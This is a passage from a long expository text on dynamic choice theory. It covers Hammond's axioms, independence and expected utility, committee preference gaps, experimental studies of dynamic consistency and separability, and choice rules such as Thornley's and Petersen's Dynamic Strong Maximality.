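The sure-thing principle requires a similar exclusion. Savage allowed "null" events. If a null event occurred, the agent would care whether it got a or b, but it is indifferent between plans that differ only in which of the two they select in that event. Hammond excludes null events in the 2022 theorem, so an agent that satisfies his conditions must give every possible state a positive probability.

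### From independence to expected utility

An agent can have an ordering that satisfies independence and still not maximise expected utility. In an example from 2022, Hammond considers an agent facing three consequences, a, b and c. It prefers the lottery with the lower probability of c, and uses the probability of a only to break ties. Suppose a is winning a prize, b is winning nothing and c is dying. If the agent maximised expected utility, it would give up b for a lottery that almost certainly gave it a, provided the risk of c was small enough. But this agent refuses, however small the risk.

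A committee can have the same structure. Suppose it ranks lotteries by a senior member's expected utility and uses a junior member's only to break ties. This committee can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences are transitive and satisfy independence. It therefore meets all three of Hammond's axioms, even in trees with chance nodes.

Continuity excludes both the cautious agent and this committee. Suppose an agent prefers p to q and q to r. As α increases from 0 to 1, the mixture αp + (1 − α)r goes from being worse than q to being better. Continuity requires the mixture to tie with q at some value of α. In 1992 Hammond stated the condition in terms of behaviour. If a move is acceptable in every one of a series of trees that differ only in the probabilities at their chance nodes, and those probabilities approach positive limits, then the move must also be acceptable in the tree with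 the limiting probabilities.

With continuity added, a standard construction gives the agent a utility function. Assign the value 1 to the best consequence under consideration and 0 to the worst. Every other consequence y ties with some mixture of these two, and v(y) is the probability of the best consequence in that mixture. By independence, we can replace each consequence in a lottery p with its mixture without making the lottery better or worse. What remains is a lottery between the best and worst consequences, in which the best has probability

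E_p[v] = the sum of p(y)v(y) over all consequences y

The agent prefers a higher chance of the best consequence, so it ranks lotteries by this expected value. Ratios of utility differences don't depend on the arbitrary choice of 0 and 1, because they measure the rate at which the agent would exchange one shift in probability for another.

### Where the two committees fail

The unanimity committee satisfies independence if each member maximises expected utility. Mixing p and q with r multiplies the difference between their expected utilities for each member by α, without changing its sign. Both members therefore prefer p′ to q′ exactly when both prefer p to q. If they disagree about p and q, they also disagree about p′ and q′, so the committee leaves both pairs unranked. In the tree T, the committee then accepts both options at m and both overall prospects, as the axioms require.

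The product committee violates independence in this tree. Take the basic seaside holiday, A = (1, 0), and the week in the mountains, B = (0, 2). The members' utilities multiply to 0 for each holiday, so the committee is indifferent between them. A coin toss between the two gives the members expected utilities of 0.5 and 1, whose product is 0.5. The committee therefore prefers the coin toss to either holiday, but independence requires a coin toss between two tied options to tie with both.

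Now suppose heads leads to a choice between A and B, while tails leads to B. If the committee chooses afresh after heads, it accepts both options. It therefore accepts two overall prospects, a coin toss between A and B and B for certain. If it chose between these prospects before the toss, it would accept only the coin toss.

| Committee | Trees with only choice nodes | A chance node, then a choice between two options |
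|---|---|---|
| Unanimity committee | Violates the axioms because of its preference gaps | Satisfies the axioms |
| Product committee | Satisfies the axioms because it has an ordering | Violates the axioms because it violates independence |

Even if the unanimity committee satisfies independence, it can choose a plan that is worse for every member in larger trees with chance nodes. Suppose the coin decides whether the members win a holiday or a night out. On heads they choose between A and B. On tails they choose between opera, worth (3, 0), and jazz, worth (0, 1). The members disagree about both choices, so the committee accepts either option at each node. It may therefore take A on heads and jazz on tails, which gives each member an expected utility of 0.5. B on heads and opera on tails would give them higher expected utilities, 1.5 and 1. The committee would reject the worse plan if it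 compared complete plans before the toss.

### A couple deciding where to live

A violation like the product committee's is easier to defend when it comes from a concern for fairness. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant gives the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to settle for life. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is stronger. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either city. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. Garrabrant assumes that neither can adequately compensate the other for moving to the wrong city.

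Garrabrant ranks lotteries by a geometric average of the members' expected utilities, which gives the same ranking as their product when both members have equal weight. He does not give utilities for the couple, so the ones below are illustrative.

| Option or plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| California | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
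| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.377 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |

If California were not a possibility, the couple would choose Boston. With an 80% chance of California, they prefer the plan with Atlanta as the fallback. Independence rules out this reversal, because the two plans differ only in what happens if the California offer fails.

The ranking reverses because the product depends on proportional changes. Without California, moving to Atlanta instead of Boston would increase Alice's utility by 75% but reduce Bob's by 80%. When Bob has a good chance of California, choosing Atlanta as the fallback increases Alice's expected utility by 15% and reduces Bob's by only about 9%. With these utilities, Atlanta becomes the better fallback once the chance of California exceeds 13/27, or about 48%.

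Suppose the couple plans on Atlanta and the offer fails. If Alice and Bob choose afresh, they compare 0.07 for Atlanta with 0.20 for Boston, and move to Boston. They have therefore followed the policy of going to California if possible and otherwise to Boston, and they ranked that policy below their original plan.

They could also lose money. If they had already arranged to move to Atlanta, they would pay a small fee to switch to Boston. Both would then be worse off than if they had chosen Boston as the fallback at the start, when it was free.

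Hammond shows that a strict violation of this kind creates a further problem if preferences are continuous, because some third option will rank between the two plans. For the couple, this could be Denver, which they can accept only before hearing about the job. It is worth 0.5 to Alice and 0.74 to Bob, a product of 0.370. A naive couple turns Denver down because it expects to follow the plan worth 0.377, but ends up following the one worth 0.360. A sophisticated couple foresees that it would choose Boston if the offer failed, so it accepts Denver. By its own ranking, it does better than the naive couple but worse than if it had followed the plan worth 0.377.

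A binding contract to move to Atlanta if the offer failed would hold the couple to that plan. Garrabrant thinks the couple should keep to the plan even without a contract, which requires them to count Bob's earlier chance of getting California even after that chance has gone.

### One utility function over richer outcomes

Some readers of Garrabrant's example object that the couple need not violate independence. They say the couple can have one ordinary utility function if the outcomes include whether Bob received the offer as well as where the couple lives. "Atlanta after a failed offer" is then a different outcome from "Atlanta when there was never an offer to hope for", so the couple can consistently prefer Atlanta to Boston in the first situation and Boston to Atlanta in the second.

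The redescription works only if the couple still prefers Atlanta when it chooses after the offer has failed. It therefore works for a couple that keeps to its plan, but not for one that makes a new choice by comparing 0.07 with 0.20.

The richer outcomes must also include how likely the failed offer had been and how good the job would have been for each partner. If Bob had only a 30% chance of California, the plan with Boston as the fallback would have a product of 0.26, against about 0.23 for the plan with Atlanta, so the couple would prefer Boston after a failed offer. The couple's utility function must therefore distinguish a failed 80% chance from a failed 30% chance. The quality of the lost job matters because a less attractive one would have done less to make up for Bob's sacrifice.

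These descriptions are hard to combine with the unrestricted domain. Hammond's axioms require a policy for trees that attach any consequence to any end point. One such tree would offer "Atlanta after an 80% chance of California failed" as a certainty, with no chance node that could have led to California. The couple could not face that tree, because the outcome includes a history that the tree does not contain. A defender of the redescription must either restrict the domain to trees that fit their outcomes' histories or explain what a choice in an impossible tree would mean.

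## The separate principles inside consequentialism, and which ones people break

Alice and Bob could switch to Boston when the job offer fails, keep to their plan for Atlanta, or foresee the switch and accept Denver at the start. Hammond's consequentialism rules out all three, but each violates a different principle within it, and someone who rejects one of these principles may still accept the others.

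### Reduction, dynamic consistency and separability

Cubitt (1996), in *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory*, derived ordering and independence from separate restrictions on choice in decision trees. Hammond and Zank follow this approach and work with three principles, which can be stated in terms of plans:

- Reduction: at the start of a tree, a plan is acceptable if and only if its result would be acceptable in a single choice among the results of all available plans.
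- Dynamic consistency: if the agent reaches a node by following an acceptable plan, the acceptable ways to continue are exactly those that belong to acceptable plans.
- Separability: the acceptable ways to continue from a node are the same as if the tree had started there.

The couple that switches to Boston violates dynamic consistency, the couple that keeps to Atlanta violates separability, and the couple that accepts Denver violates reduction. An agent that satisfies reduction and dynamic consistency ends up with exactly the results in C(F), where F is the set of all results attainable in the tree. If it also satisfies separability, the same holds for every subtree.

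Reduction covers both choices and lotteries. An agent reduces staged choices if it treats picking a country and then a city the same as picking the city from one long list. It reduces compound lotteries if it treats a 50% chance of getting a 50% chance at a prize the same as a 25% chance at the prize.

McClennen divides reduction differently, into two conditions. As Lotito explains, he imagines adding a mechanism to the tree that lets the agent choose a complete plan at the start and then makes all the later moves automatically. The tree with the mechanism is the problem's normal form, and the original tree, in which the agent moves node by node, is its extensive form. "Simple reduction" requires the agent to judge plans in the normal form by their overall prospects. "Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence" requires the same plans to be acceptable in both forms. In his book chapter *Consequentialist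 constructions* (1990), McClennen finds both conditions in Hammond's consequentialism.

### What ordering and independence each require

Cubitt's main result is that the requirements on dynamic choice that support ordering differ from those that support independence. Comparing the trees in the two proofs shows the difference.

The tree in the ordering proof has no chance node, so there are no compound lotteries to reduce. But the agent must still reduce staged choices, which means treating "go to m, then pick x" like picking x from the full menu.

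In the independence proof, the agent makes only one choice, after a chance event, so there is no sequence of choices to reduce. But the agent must still reduce compound lotteries, by treating a probability α of getting p and 1 − α of getting r as the single lottery p′.

Dynamic consistency and separability also do different work in the two proofs:

| Principle | Needed for ordering | Needed for independence |
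|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Staged choices count as one choice | Compound lotteries count as one lottery |
| Dynamic consistency | Plans remain in force after the agent's own moves | Plans remain in force after chance events |
| Separability | Options passed up do not matter | Events that did not occur do not matter |

An agent can therefore accept everything in one column and reject something in the other. For example, a couple who care about a job that Bob nearly got, but not about a hotel they decided against, could have an ordering without satisfying independence. Rival theories of choice also reject different principles. According to *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, cumulative prospect theory gives up independence, whereas the philosopher Isaac Levi's decision theory gives up at least ordering.

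The ordering proof also shows which part of dynamic consistency the unanimity committee violates. McClennen builds dynamic consistency from two conditions, inclusion and exclusion. Together they require that an acceptable plan stay acceptable when the time comes to carry it out, and that a continuation the agent ruled out at the start stay ruled out. The pairwise rule in Hammond's proof depends on the first requirement, and the substitution rule depends on the second.

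Suppose the unanimity committee can book the better hotel (A+) today or choose next week between the basic hotel (A) and the mountains (B). If it accepts reduction and separability, its acceptable plans today are A+ and B, and next week its acceptable options are A and B. It never has to abandon a plan, because B is still acceptable next week, but it may also take A, which it had ruled out.

### How the vocabulary changes between writers

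Writers on dynamic choice use "consequentialism" and "dynamic consistency" for different principles. Levi's *Consequentialism and sequential choice* (2012) starts from Hammond's remark that valuing acts by their consequences is an almost unquestioned hypothesis of decision theory.

| Writer | "Consequentialism" | "Dynamic consistency" | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond | Acceptable results depend only on what is attainable, not on the tree's shape | Roughly separability | "Consistency", also for separability |
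| Machina | Separability | Carrying out the original plan | "Reduction of compound lotteries" |
| McClennen | Hammond's principle, which he splits into parts | Carrying out the original plan | "SR" and "NEC" for the parts of reduction, "SEP" for separability |
| Cubitt | Hammond's principle, which he relates to separate requirements | Carrying out the original plan | "Timing independence": choosing before or after a chance event makes no difference |
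| Levi | Valuing acts by their consequences | Frames the issue as normal versus extensive form | "Tree form", for extensive form |

Machina defends agents who violate "consequentialism" to preserve "dynamic consistency". The same agents violate dynamic consistency as Hammond uses the term. Machina and Hammond disagree about whether rationality requires separability, but anyone who compares only their terms could think they disagree about whether people should keep to their plans.

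Lotito finds a further sense of "consistent" in two papers that Hammond wrote in 1982. An agent's behaviour is always consistent in this sense, because whatever moves it makes in a decision tree carry out some available plan. The meaning of "consequence" also varies. Levi describes an option whose sure consequence is that the agent must choose again, while Hammond attaches consequences only to the end points of a tree.

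The definition of a plan matters too. Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, note that Hammond's plans cover every choice node in the tree, while McClennen's and Cubitt's cover only the nodes that an agent could reach by following the plan. Hill (2020) argues that the standard formal statement of dynamic consistency is mistaken, and that a better one would remove the conflict between dynamic consistency and preferences that violate expected utility theory.

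### One tree and three ways to choose in it

Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, states that if an agent's preferences form a continuous ordering, and the agent accepts separability and the reduction of compound lotteries, then the agent is dynamically consistent in all trees if and only if its preferences satisfy independence. An agent with such an ordering who violates independence must therefore give up at least one of separability, reduction and dynamic consistency.

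McClennen illustrates the options with a tree built from a problem by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An agent prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Multiplying the probabilities in the first comparison by 0.34 gives those in the second, so independence requires the agent to favour the same prize in both. Economists call this violation of independence the common ratio effect.

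At the start of the tree, the agent can accept a ticket that pays $2,401 with probability 0.34 and $1 otherwise. If it declines, it has a 66% chance of getting nothing and a 34% chance of reaching a choice node. There it can take $2,400 for certain or gamble on a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Judged as overall prospects, declining and then gambling is best, accepting the ticket is second, and declining and then taking the $2,400 is worst.

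If the agent drops dynamic consistency, it declines the ticket and plans to gamble. When it reaches the choice node, it compares the options afresh and takes the $2,400 instead. Its overall prospect is then a 34% chance of $2,400. This plan is dominated, because the ticket would have paid a dollar more whatever happened. The agent follows it only because it expected to gamble at the choice node.

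If the agent drops separability, it again declines the ticket and plans to gamble, but it carries out the plan, even though it would take the $2,400 if offered the same two options with no history. This agent is McClennen's resolute chooser. Machina reaches the same behaviour by having the agent count the 66% risk as something it has already borne, so it still compares the overall prospects at the node.

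If the agent drops reduction, it can predict at the start that it would take the $2,400 at the choice node. It concludes that it cannot carry out the plan to gamble, compares the remaining prospects, and accepts the ticket. This agent, called the sophisticated chooser, does what it planned and treats the later node as a fresh choice, but it rejects a plan whose prospect it would have chosen in a single decision. McClennen says it violates normal-form/extensive-form coincidence, because it would choose the plan to gamble if a mechanism could carry it out.

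Etchart-Vincent classifies the same behaviour differently. She calls an agent dynamically consistent if it makes the same moves in a tree as it would if it had to choose them all at the start. By this test the sophisticated chooser is dynamically inconsistent, because it gives up its best plan before its first move. The two writers disagree only about the label, and both agree that the agent ends up with the ticket and would have preferred the prospect it gave up.

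An agent could also accept the ticket because it doesn't reduce compound lotteries. Suppose it folds back, replacing the gamble with the sure sum it finds equally good. That sum is less than $2,400, so the agent ranks the plan to gamble below the plan to take the $2,400, and ranks both below the ticket. Unlike the sophisticated chooser, this agent does not give up a plan that it would like to carry out. It violates reduction because it would still prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400 if each were a single lottery.

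### Choosing before or after a chance event

The common ratio effect is well established, so economists have tried to find out which principle people break. They compare versions of a problem that differ in only one respect, such as whether people choose before or after a draw.

Such an experiment is hard to design. Researchers often give each subject many tasks and pay for one picked at random. But this makes the whole session one large decision tree with a chance node at the end, and predicting behaviour in that tree requires the principles under test. Paying for every task is no better, because winnings from one task can affect choices in the next. The cleanest solution is to give each subject one real decision, but this requires many more subjects.

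Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, used this single-task design to test four principles with real money. They found violations of timing independence. People chose differently when they had to commit before a chance event than when they could choose after it, which is evidence against dynamic consistency. *Are bygones bygones?*, a later draft paper by Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), notes that the 1998 subjects showed only a relatively weak common ratio effect. The experiment was therefore not a severe test of separability, because people have less reason to violate it if their preferences nearly satisfy independence.

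Hey and Paradiso approached timing through prices instead of choices. They asked 40 students at the University of York how much they would pay to play three versions of the same problem. In the sequential version, students chose between two options after surviving a draw. In the planned version, they committed themselves to an option before the draw. In the static version, they chose between two lotteries with the same overall probabilities. Students bid for each version in an auction in which the highest bidder would pay the second-highest bid. There were three sets of prizes, and these were the average bids:

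| Version | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | £4.51 | £3.30 | £7.77 |
| Planned | £2.42 | £1.93 | £4.06 |
| Static | £3.92 | £3.24 | £6.99 |
| Average payout of the riskier option | £2.88 | £3.36 | £2.40 |

Students offered 42% to 48% less for the planned version than for the sequential one. Their bids for the sequential and static versions did not differ significantly. Hey and Paradiso conclude that timing independence does not describe people's preferences. They suggest that people may dislike committing themselves because they do not know what they will want later, or because they like to put decisions off.

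Neither explanation fits the static version well, since students had to choose before the draw there too. The way the planned version presented the decision may have mattered more than its timing. The size of the bids also suggests that many students were not valuing the problems carefully. In the third set, the riskier option paid £2.40 on average and the safer one £1.20, yet students bid £7.77 for the sequential version. Hey and Paradiso acknowledge that preferring one version of a problem is different from choosing differently in it. A student could dislike having to commit and still pick the same option in all three versions.

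### Whether people let bygones be bygones

Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) tested separability alone in *Are Bygones Bygones?*. Each subject who reached the decision chose between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. A group of 48 made the choice immediately. Another 162 first had to pick one of eight squares on a screen, knowing that six of the squares would end the task and leave them with nothing. A further 167 had to pick six of the eight squares, one after another, knowing that one square would end the task. Subjects in both of these groups had a one-in-four chance of reaching the choice. Fifty reached it after the single pick, and 46 after the six picks.

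Violations were plausible in either direction. If subjects reason as Machina describes, they look back at the whole tree when they reach the choice. They then compare a 20% chance of £14 with a 25% chance of £8, and at such low odds most people prefer the larger prize. Survivors should therefore gamble more than people without a history. But psychologists have found that good moods make people more cautious about serious risks, so someone who has just survived six picks may gamble less.

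The results support neither prediction. Of those who chose immediately, 56% took the risky option, compared with 48% of those who survived one pick and 52% of those who survived six. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. When the experimenters asked the 144 people who made a choice to explain it, only four mentioned anything that had happened earlier.

The subjects did violate independence. In hypothetical questions afterwards, 53% preferred an 80% chance of £12 to £8 for certain, but 88% preferred a 4% chance of £12 to a 5% chance of £8. Across two such pairs of questions, 55% of subjects showed the common ratio effect and no violation in the opposite direction. So we can't explain the result by assuming that every subject maximises expected utility.

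The data still don't rule out a modest effect. Survivors as a whole took the risky option 6 percentage points less often than those without a history, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23 points less to 11 points more. If everyone looked back as Machina describes, the increase might be much larger than 11 points. In a pair of questions with prizes of £30 and £18, cutting the probabilities to a fifth of their original values increased risk-taking by 34 points. However, the 2005 draft reports that halving the probabilities in the £12 and £8 question made no difference. Nobody asked the subjects about the exact odds they had faced in the main task, so it is uncertain how large an increase to expect.

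Cubitt and Sugden's *Dynamic decision-making under uncertainty* (2001) used accumulator gambles, in which winnings build up over several rounds, to recreate the hope, fear and regret of real risk-taking. According to Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, this study, the 1998 experiment and one by the psychologist Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues all found more evidence against other principles than against separability.

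### Unknown probabilities

The same conflict between principles arises when people dislike unknown probabilities (ambiguity aversion). Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, studied this conflict with 157 subjects in Rotterdam. Like Machina, they use "consequentialism" to mean separability.

A volunteer filled a bag with 200 numbered cards, 100 odd and 100 even. Each hundred contained 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow. Subjects did not know the split between blue and yellow, which was the same in both hundreds. They could win €10 by naming the colour of the card the volunteer had drawn. They first named one colour in case the number was odd and one in case it was even.

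An ambiguity-averse subject can avoid depending on the unknown split by naming blue for odd and yellow for even, or the reverse. If there are M blue cards with odd numbers, there are 67 − M yellow cards with even numbers, so exactly 67 of the 200 cards win. Naming red both times also avoids ambiguity, but only 66 cards win.

The volunteer then announced whether the number was odd or even, and subjects named a colour again. If the number was odd, someone who had named blue for odd and yellow for even could stay with blue, which had an unknown number of winning cards out of 100, or switch to red, which had a known 33. Dynamic consistency requires this person to stay with blue, whereas separability requires them to choose as they would from a fresh bag of 100 cards, so an ambiguity-averse person would pick red. Each subject had also bet on such a bag earlier, so Bleichrodt and colleagues could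 compare the two choices.

Overall, 66% of subjects satisfied dynamic consistency and 73% satisfied separability. The gap was wider among the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, of whom 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated separability. Among the 66 ambiguity-neutral subjects, 21% violated each principle.

The 66% figure probably exaggerates how often people carry out a considered plan. Forty-three subjects named red both times at the start, even though this gave them a lower chance of winning, and then had no reason to switch. If their choices do not count as dynamically consistent, the figure falls to 39%. The clearest evidence comes from the 22 ambiguity-averse subjects who began by combining blue and yellow. After the announcement, 17 switched to red and only four kept to their plan.

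In an earlier experiment, published in 2012, Adam Dominiak and colleagues asked subjects to imagine receiving similar information. They found separability in 73% of subjects, the same proportion as in Rotterdam, and dynamic consistency in 32%. This agreement makes the Rotterdam result more credible, though both Rotterdam tests have weaknesses. The separability test compares bags filled by different volunteers, and a subject who trusted one volunteer more than the other might choose differently because of that. The stakes were also low, since giving up one winning card in 200 costs five cents on average.

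Because subjects in Rotterdam did not know that they would get a second choice, the experiment could not show whether they would have planned around a change of mind. John Hey and Gianna Lotito examined this in *Naive, resolute or sophisticated?* (2009) by observing both what subjects chose and how they valued each decision tree. Naive and resolute subjects should value a tree equally because both expect to follow the best plan, though only resolute subjects actually follow it. Sophisticated subjects should value the tree less if they expect to depart from that plan. Hey and Lotito classified most of their subjects as naive or resolute, and very few as sophisticated.

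Their result is harder to reconcile with the separability experiments, because resolute subjects violate separability. Which principle people break may depend on the problem. *When Allais meets Ulysses* tested dynamic consistency, separability and the reduction of compound lotteries on the same subjects while varying the prizes and probabilities. It found that the level of the probabilities had an important influence on violations of reduction. An experiment with one set of probabilities may therefore give a poor estimate of how often people violate a principle in general.

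### From individual behaviour to committees

Most people in these experiments gave up dynamic consistency more readily than separability, but this does not show that dynamic consistency is less rational to keep. In Rotterdam, 27% of subjects also chose a bet with a lower known chance of winning than another bet, which is not evidence that a lower chance is better. And people may ignore the past out of habit or to save effort, without thinking that rationality requires it.

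Hey and Paradiso nevertheless ask whether timing independence can remain a norm if timing affects what people want. The answer depends on why timing affects them. If people dislike early commitment because their preferences may change, a theory that ignores this leaves out something they have reason to care about. If they misunderstand the planned version, a clearer explanation should remove the effect. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by showing subjects that their choices conflict and asking whether they want to revise them. Bleichrodt and colleagues taught their subjects how to combine blue and yellow, but did not tell them when a later choice contradicted an earlier one.

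Behaviour bears more directly on which advice people can follow. Etchart-Vincent argues that a rule for dynamic choice should be psychologically feasible and easy enough to compute, as well as normatively defensible. In her view, sophisticated choice is feasible and easy to compute but has normative weaknesses, while resolute choice has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. If few people predict their own changes of mind, they may need outside support, such as a binding commitment, to follow advice to choose in a sophisticated way.

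The feasibility of resolute choice may be quite different for a committee. All the subjects in these experiments decided alone, and they violated independence because of their own attitudes to risk or ambiguity, whereas the product committee violates it out of concern for fairness. A committee can record its plan in the minutes and appoint someone to enforce it, which may make resolute choice easier than it is for one person. But its membership may change between meetings, and new members may not feel bound by a plan they never accepted.

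The evidence is weaker still for the unanimity committee, whose difficulty is with ordering. In the experiments with the squares, the draws in York and the odd or even cards, a chance event came before a choice. Those experiments tested whether people care about events that did not occur, which is the part of separability needed for independence. The unanimity committee has to decide whether an option it passed up should matter. A person who ignores six squares on a screen might still refuse the basic hotel after turning down the better one.

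## Choice rules that let a committee with preference gaps avoid losses

A unanimity committee that chooses afresh at every node may give up the better seaside hotel (A+) for the mountains (B) and then end up in the basic hotel (A). Several rules would prevent this without settling the members' disagreement about the mountains. The rules differ in how much the committee must remember and how far ahead it must look.

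Two trees are enough to compare the rules. In the downgrade tree, the committee holds a booking for A+, can swap it for B, and can then swap B for A. In the upgrade tree, the committee holds a booking for A, can swap it for B, and can then swap B for A+. Refusing a swap ends the tree, and the committee knows all the offers in advance. The utilities are still A = (1, 0), A+ = (2, 1) and B = (0, 2).

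### Vetoes

The simplest rule is to accept a swap only if every member gains. This works in the downgrade tree, where swapping A+ for B would reduce the first member's utility from 2 to 0, so the committee refuses and keeps A+. In the upgrade tree, swapping A for B would reduce the first member's utility from 1 to 0, so the committee refuses again and is left with A, although it could have reached A+.

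Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, illustrate the same problem with pizza. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They therefore cannot get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth had argued four years earlier that a committee loses nothing by refusing to trade in either direction, but the article retracts that view. Wentworth and Lorell propose that John and David sign a contract giving up some of their vetoes before any offers arrive.

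Under a looser rule, the committee refuses a swap only if some member would lose. If a free breakfast would please the first member and make no difference to the second, the committee accepts it under the looser rule but not under the stricter one. Neither tree contains a swap to which a member is indifferent, so under the looser rule the committee also ends up with A+ in the downgrade tree and A in the upgrade tree.

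Under both rules, no single swap can make a member worse off, so no series of swaps can leave a member worse off than at the start. But the committee may miss a gain, and its result depends on what it holds first. The committee can reach the same results in the two trees, yet it ends up with A+ in one and A in the other, so it violates Hammond's consequentialism too.

### Remembering what was passed up

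In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule under which an agent remembers the options it has turned down and does not later choose anything it likes less than one of them. The idea arose from work on AI systems that accept shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training such systems to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length.

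In the downgrade tree, the committee may keep A+ or swap it for B. If it swaps, it has turned down A+, so it cannot later take A. It ends up with A+ or B, the options it would accept if it chose among all three at a single meeting.

A rule like this does not force a committee that plans ahead to act against its own preferences. Suppose the committee has passed up x and must now choose between y and z. The rule excludes y because the committee prefers x to y. Taking z would go against the committee's preferences only if it preferred y to z. But strict preference is transitive, so it would then prefer x to z as well. Both remaining options would be worse than x, and a committee that planned ahead would not have passed up x to reach them.

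Thornley's proof assumes that the agent knows what offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. He argues that without this knowledge, a loss may be due to the agent's ignorance rather than a defect in its preferences.

The rule does not help in the upgrade tree, because it considers only what the committee has already turned down. The committee has turned nothing down when it receives the first offer, so it may keep A. Thornley later extended the rule to cover this case. Under the extended rule, the committee considers complete sequences of trades and rejects a sequence if another is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the sequences that remain. The committee must then swap A for B, after which it may keep B or continue to A+.

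Wentworth objected that an agent often does not know which trades it will be offered. The extended rule can still apply if the agent has probabilities for them. Suppose the committee in the upgrade tree will be offered A+ with probability q if it swaps A for B. The plan to swap and then accept A+ if offered has an expected utility of 2q for the first member and 2 − q for the second. Keeping A gives them 1 and 0. When q is greater than 1/2, both members prefer the plan, so the committee has to make the first swap. When q is less than 1/2, the first member prefers to keep A and the second prefers the plan, so the committee may do either.

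### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a more formal rule and proves what it guarantees. The rule builds on strong maximality, a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Strong maximality first eliminates every option that is worse than another available option, then any remaining option that ties with one already eliminated. For example, suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, considers coffee and cocoa equally good, and has a preference gap between tea and cocoa. Neither tea nor coffee is better than cocoa, but strong maximality eliminates cocoa because it ties with coffee, which is worse than tea.

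The person in this example has intransitive preferences. Bradley thinks rationality requires only a weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict one. He shows that agents who meet this condition, and only they, always have at least one strongly maximal option. The unanimity committee's preferences are transitive if it counts two options as tied only when both members are indifferent between them. For this committee, strong maximality permits any option that no other option beats.

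Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), applies to plans. A plan is acceptable at a node if it passes two tests:

- It is strongly maximal among the plans still available.
- No other plan that passes the first test was more choiceworthy at an earlier node.

In the downgrade tree, the plans that lead to A+ and B are acceptable at the start, but the plan that leads to A is not, because A+ beats A. If the committee swaps A+ for B, both A and B pass the first test at the next node, but A fails the second test because B was acceptable at the start and A was not. In the upgrade tree, keeping A fails the first test at the start, so the committee has to swap A for B and may then choose B or A+.

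| Rule | Possible results in the downgrade tree | Possible results in the upgrade tree |
|---|---|---|
| Choose afresh at each node, one swap at a time | A+, B or A | A, B or A+ |
| Accept a swap only if every member gains | A+ | A |
| Refuse a swap if any member loses | A+ | A |
| Thornley's original rule | A+ or B | A, B or A+ |
| Thornley's extended rule | A+ or B | A+ or B |
| DSM | A+ or B | A+ or B |

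DSM uses the past only to choose between plans that are already strongly maximal, so it never requires the committee to take something it likes less than another available option. This makes it more robust than Thornley's original rule when something unexpected happens. Suppose the committee gives up A+ for B, and then the road to the mountains closes, leaving only A and a hotel that both members like even less. Thornley's original rule would forbid both because they are worse than A+, while DSM would select A.

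### Being forced into a loss and being permitted one

Even without any of these rules, the downgrade tree does not force the committee to lose. The committee may swap A+ for B and then decline to swap B for A. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step, and non-forcing if going along is never irrational but the agent could also refuse at some step. He thinks non-forcing pumps are an implausible way to exploit people. Someone who tried this one on the committee might only get it to exchange a mountain holiday for a seaside one.

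Petersen uses the same distinction to define two standards. An agent is unexploitable if no money pump can force it into a loss. It is opportunistic if its choice rule never permits it to accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. An opportunistic agent is therefore also unexploitable.

Petersen's first proposition is that an agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences is unexploitable when there is no uncertainty, even if it applies strong maximality myopically, to one choice at a time. Such an agent has to accept a trade only if it strictly prefers it, and no series of such trades can leave it with something worse than it started with. The unanimity committee is unexploitable in this sense, but it is not opportunistic if it chooses afresh at each node.

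Gustafsson nevertheless constructs a forcing pump against preference gaps. Suppose a fee reduces each member's utility by 0.1. The committee receives a series of offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. It can take the better hotel and pay one fee, or go on.
2. It can take the better hotel and pay two fees, or go on.
3. It can take the mountains for free, or go on.
4. It must choose between the better hotel for free and the mountains for one fee.

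At step 4 the members disagree, so the committee might choose either option. At step 3, going on could therefore leave it with the mountains and a fee, which is worse than the free mountains it could have now, and could not lead to anything both members prefer to them. So a cautious committee takes the mountains. At step 2 it then chooses between the hotel with two fees and the free mountains, and again might choose either. At step 1, going on could leave it paying two fees for the hotel, and could not lead to anything both members prefer to the hotel with one fee. The committee therefore pays one fee, although it could have had the hotel for free by waiting until step 4.

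Petersen's first proposition does not apply to this committee, because it looks ahead. A myopic committee would refuse to pay for a hotel it could keep. The money pump works on a committee that predicts its future choices but ignores its past ones.

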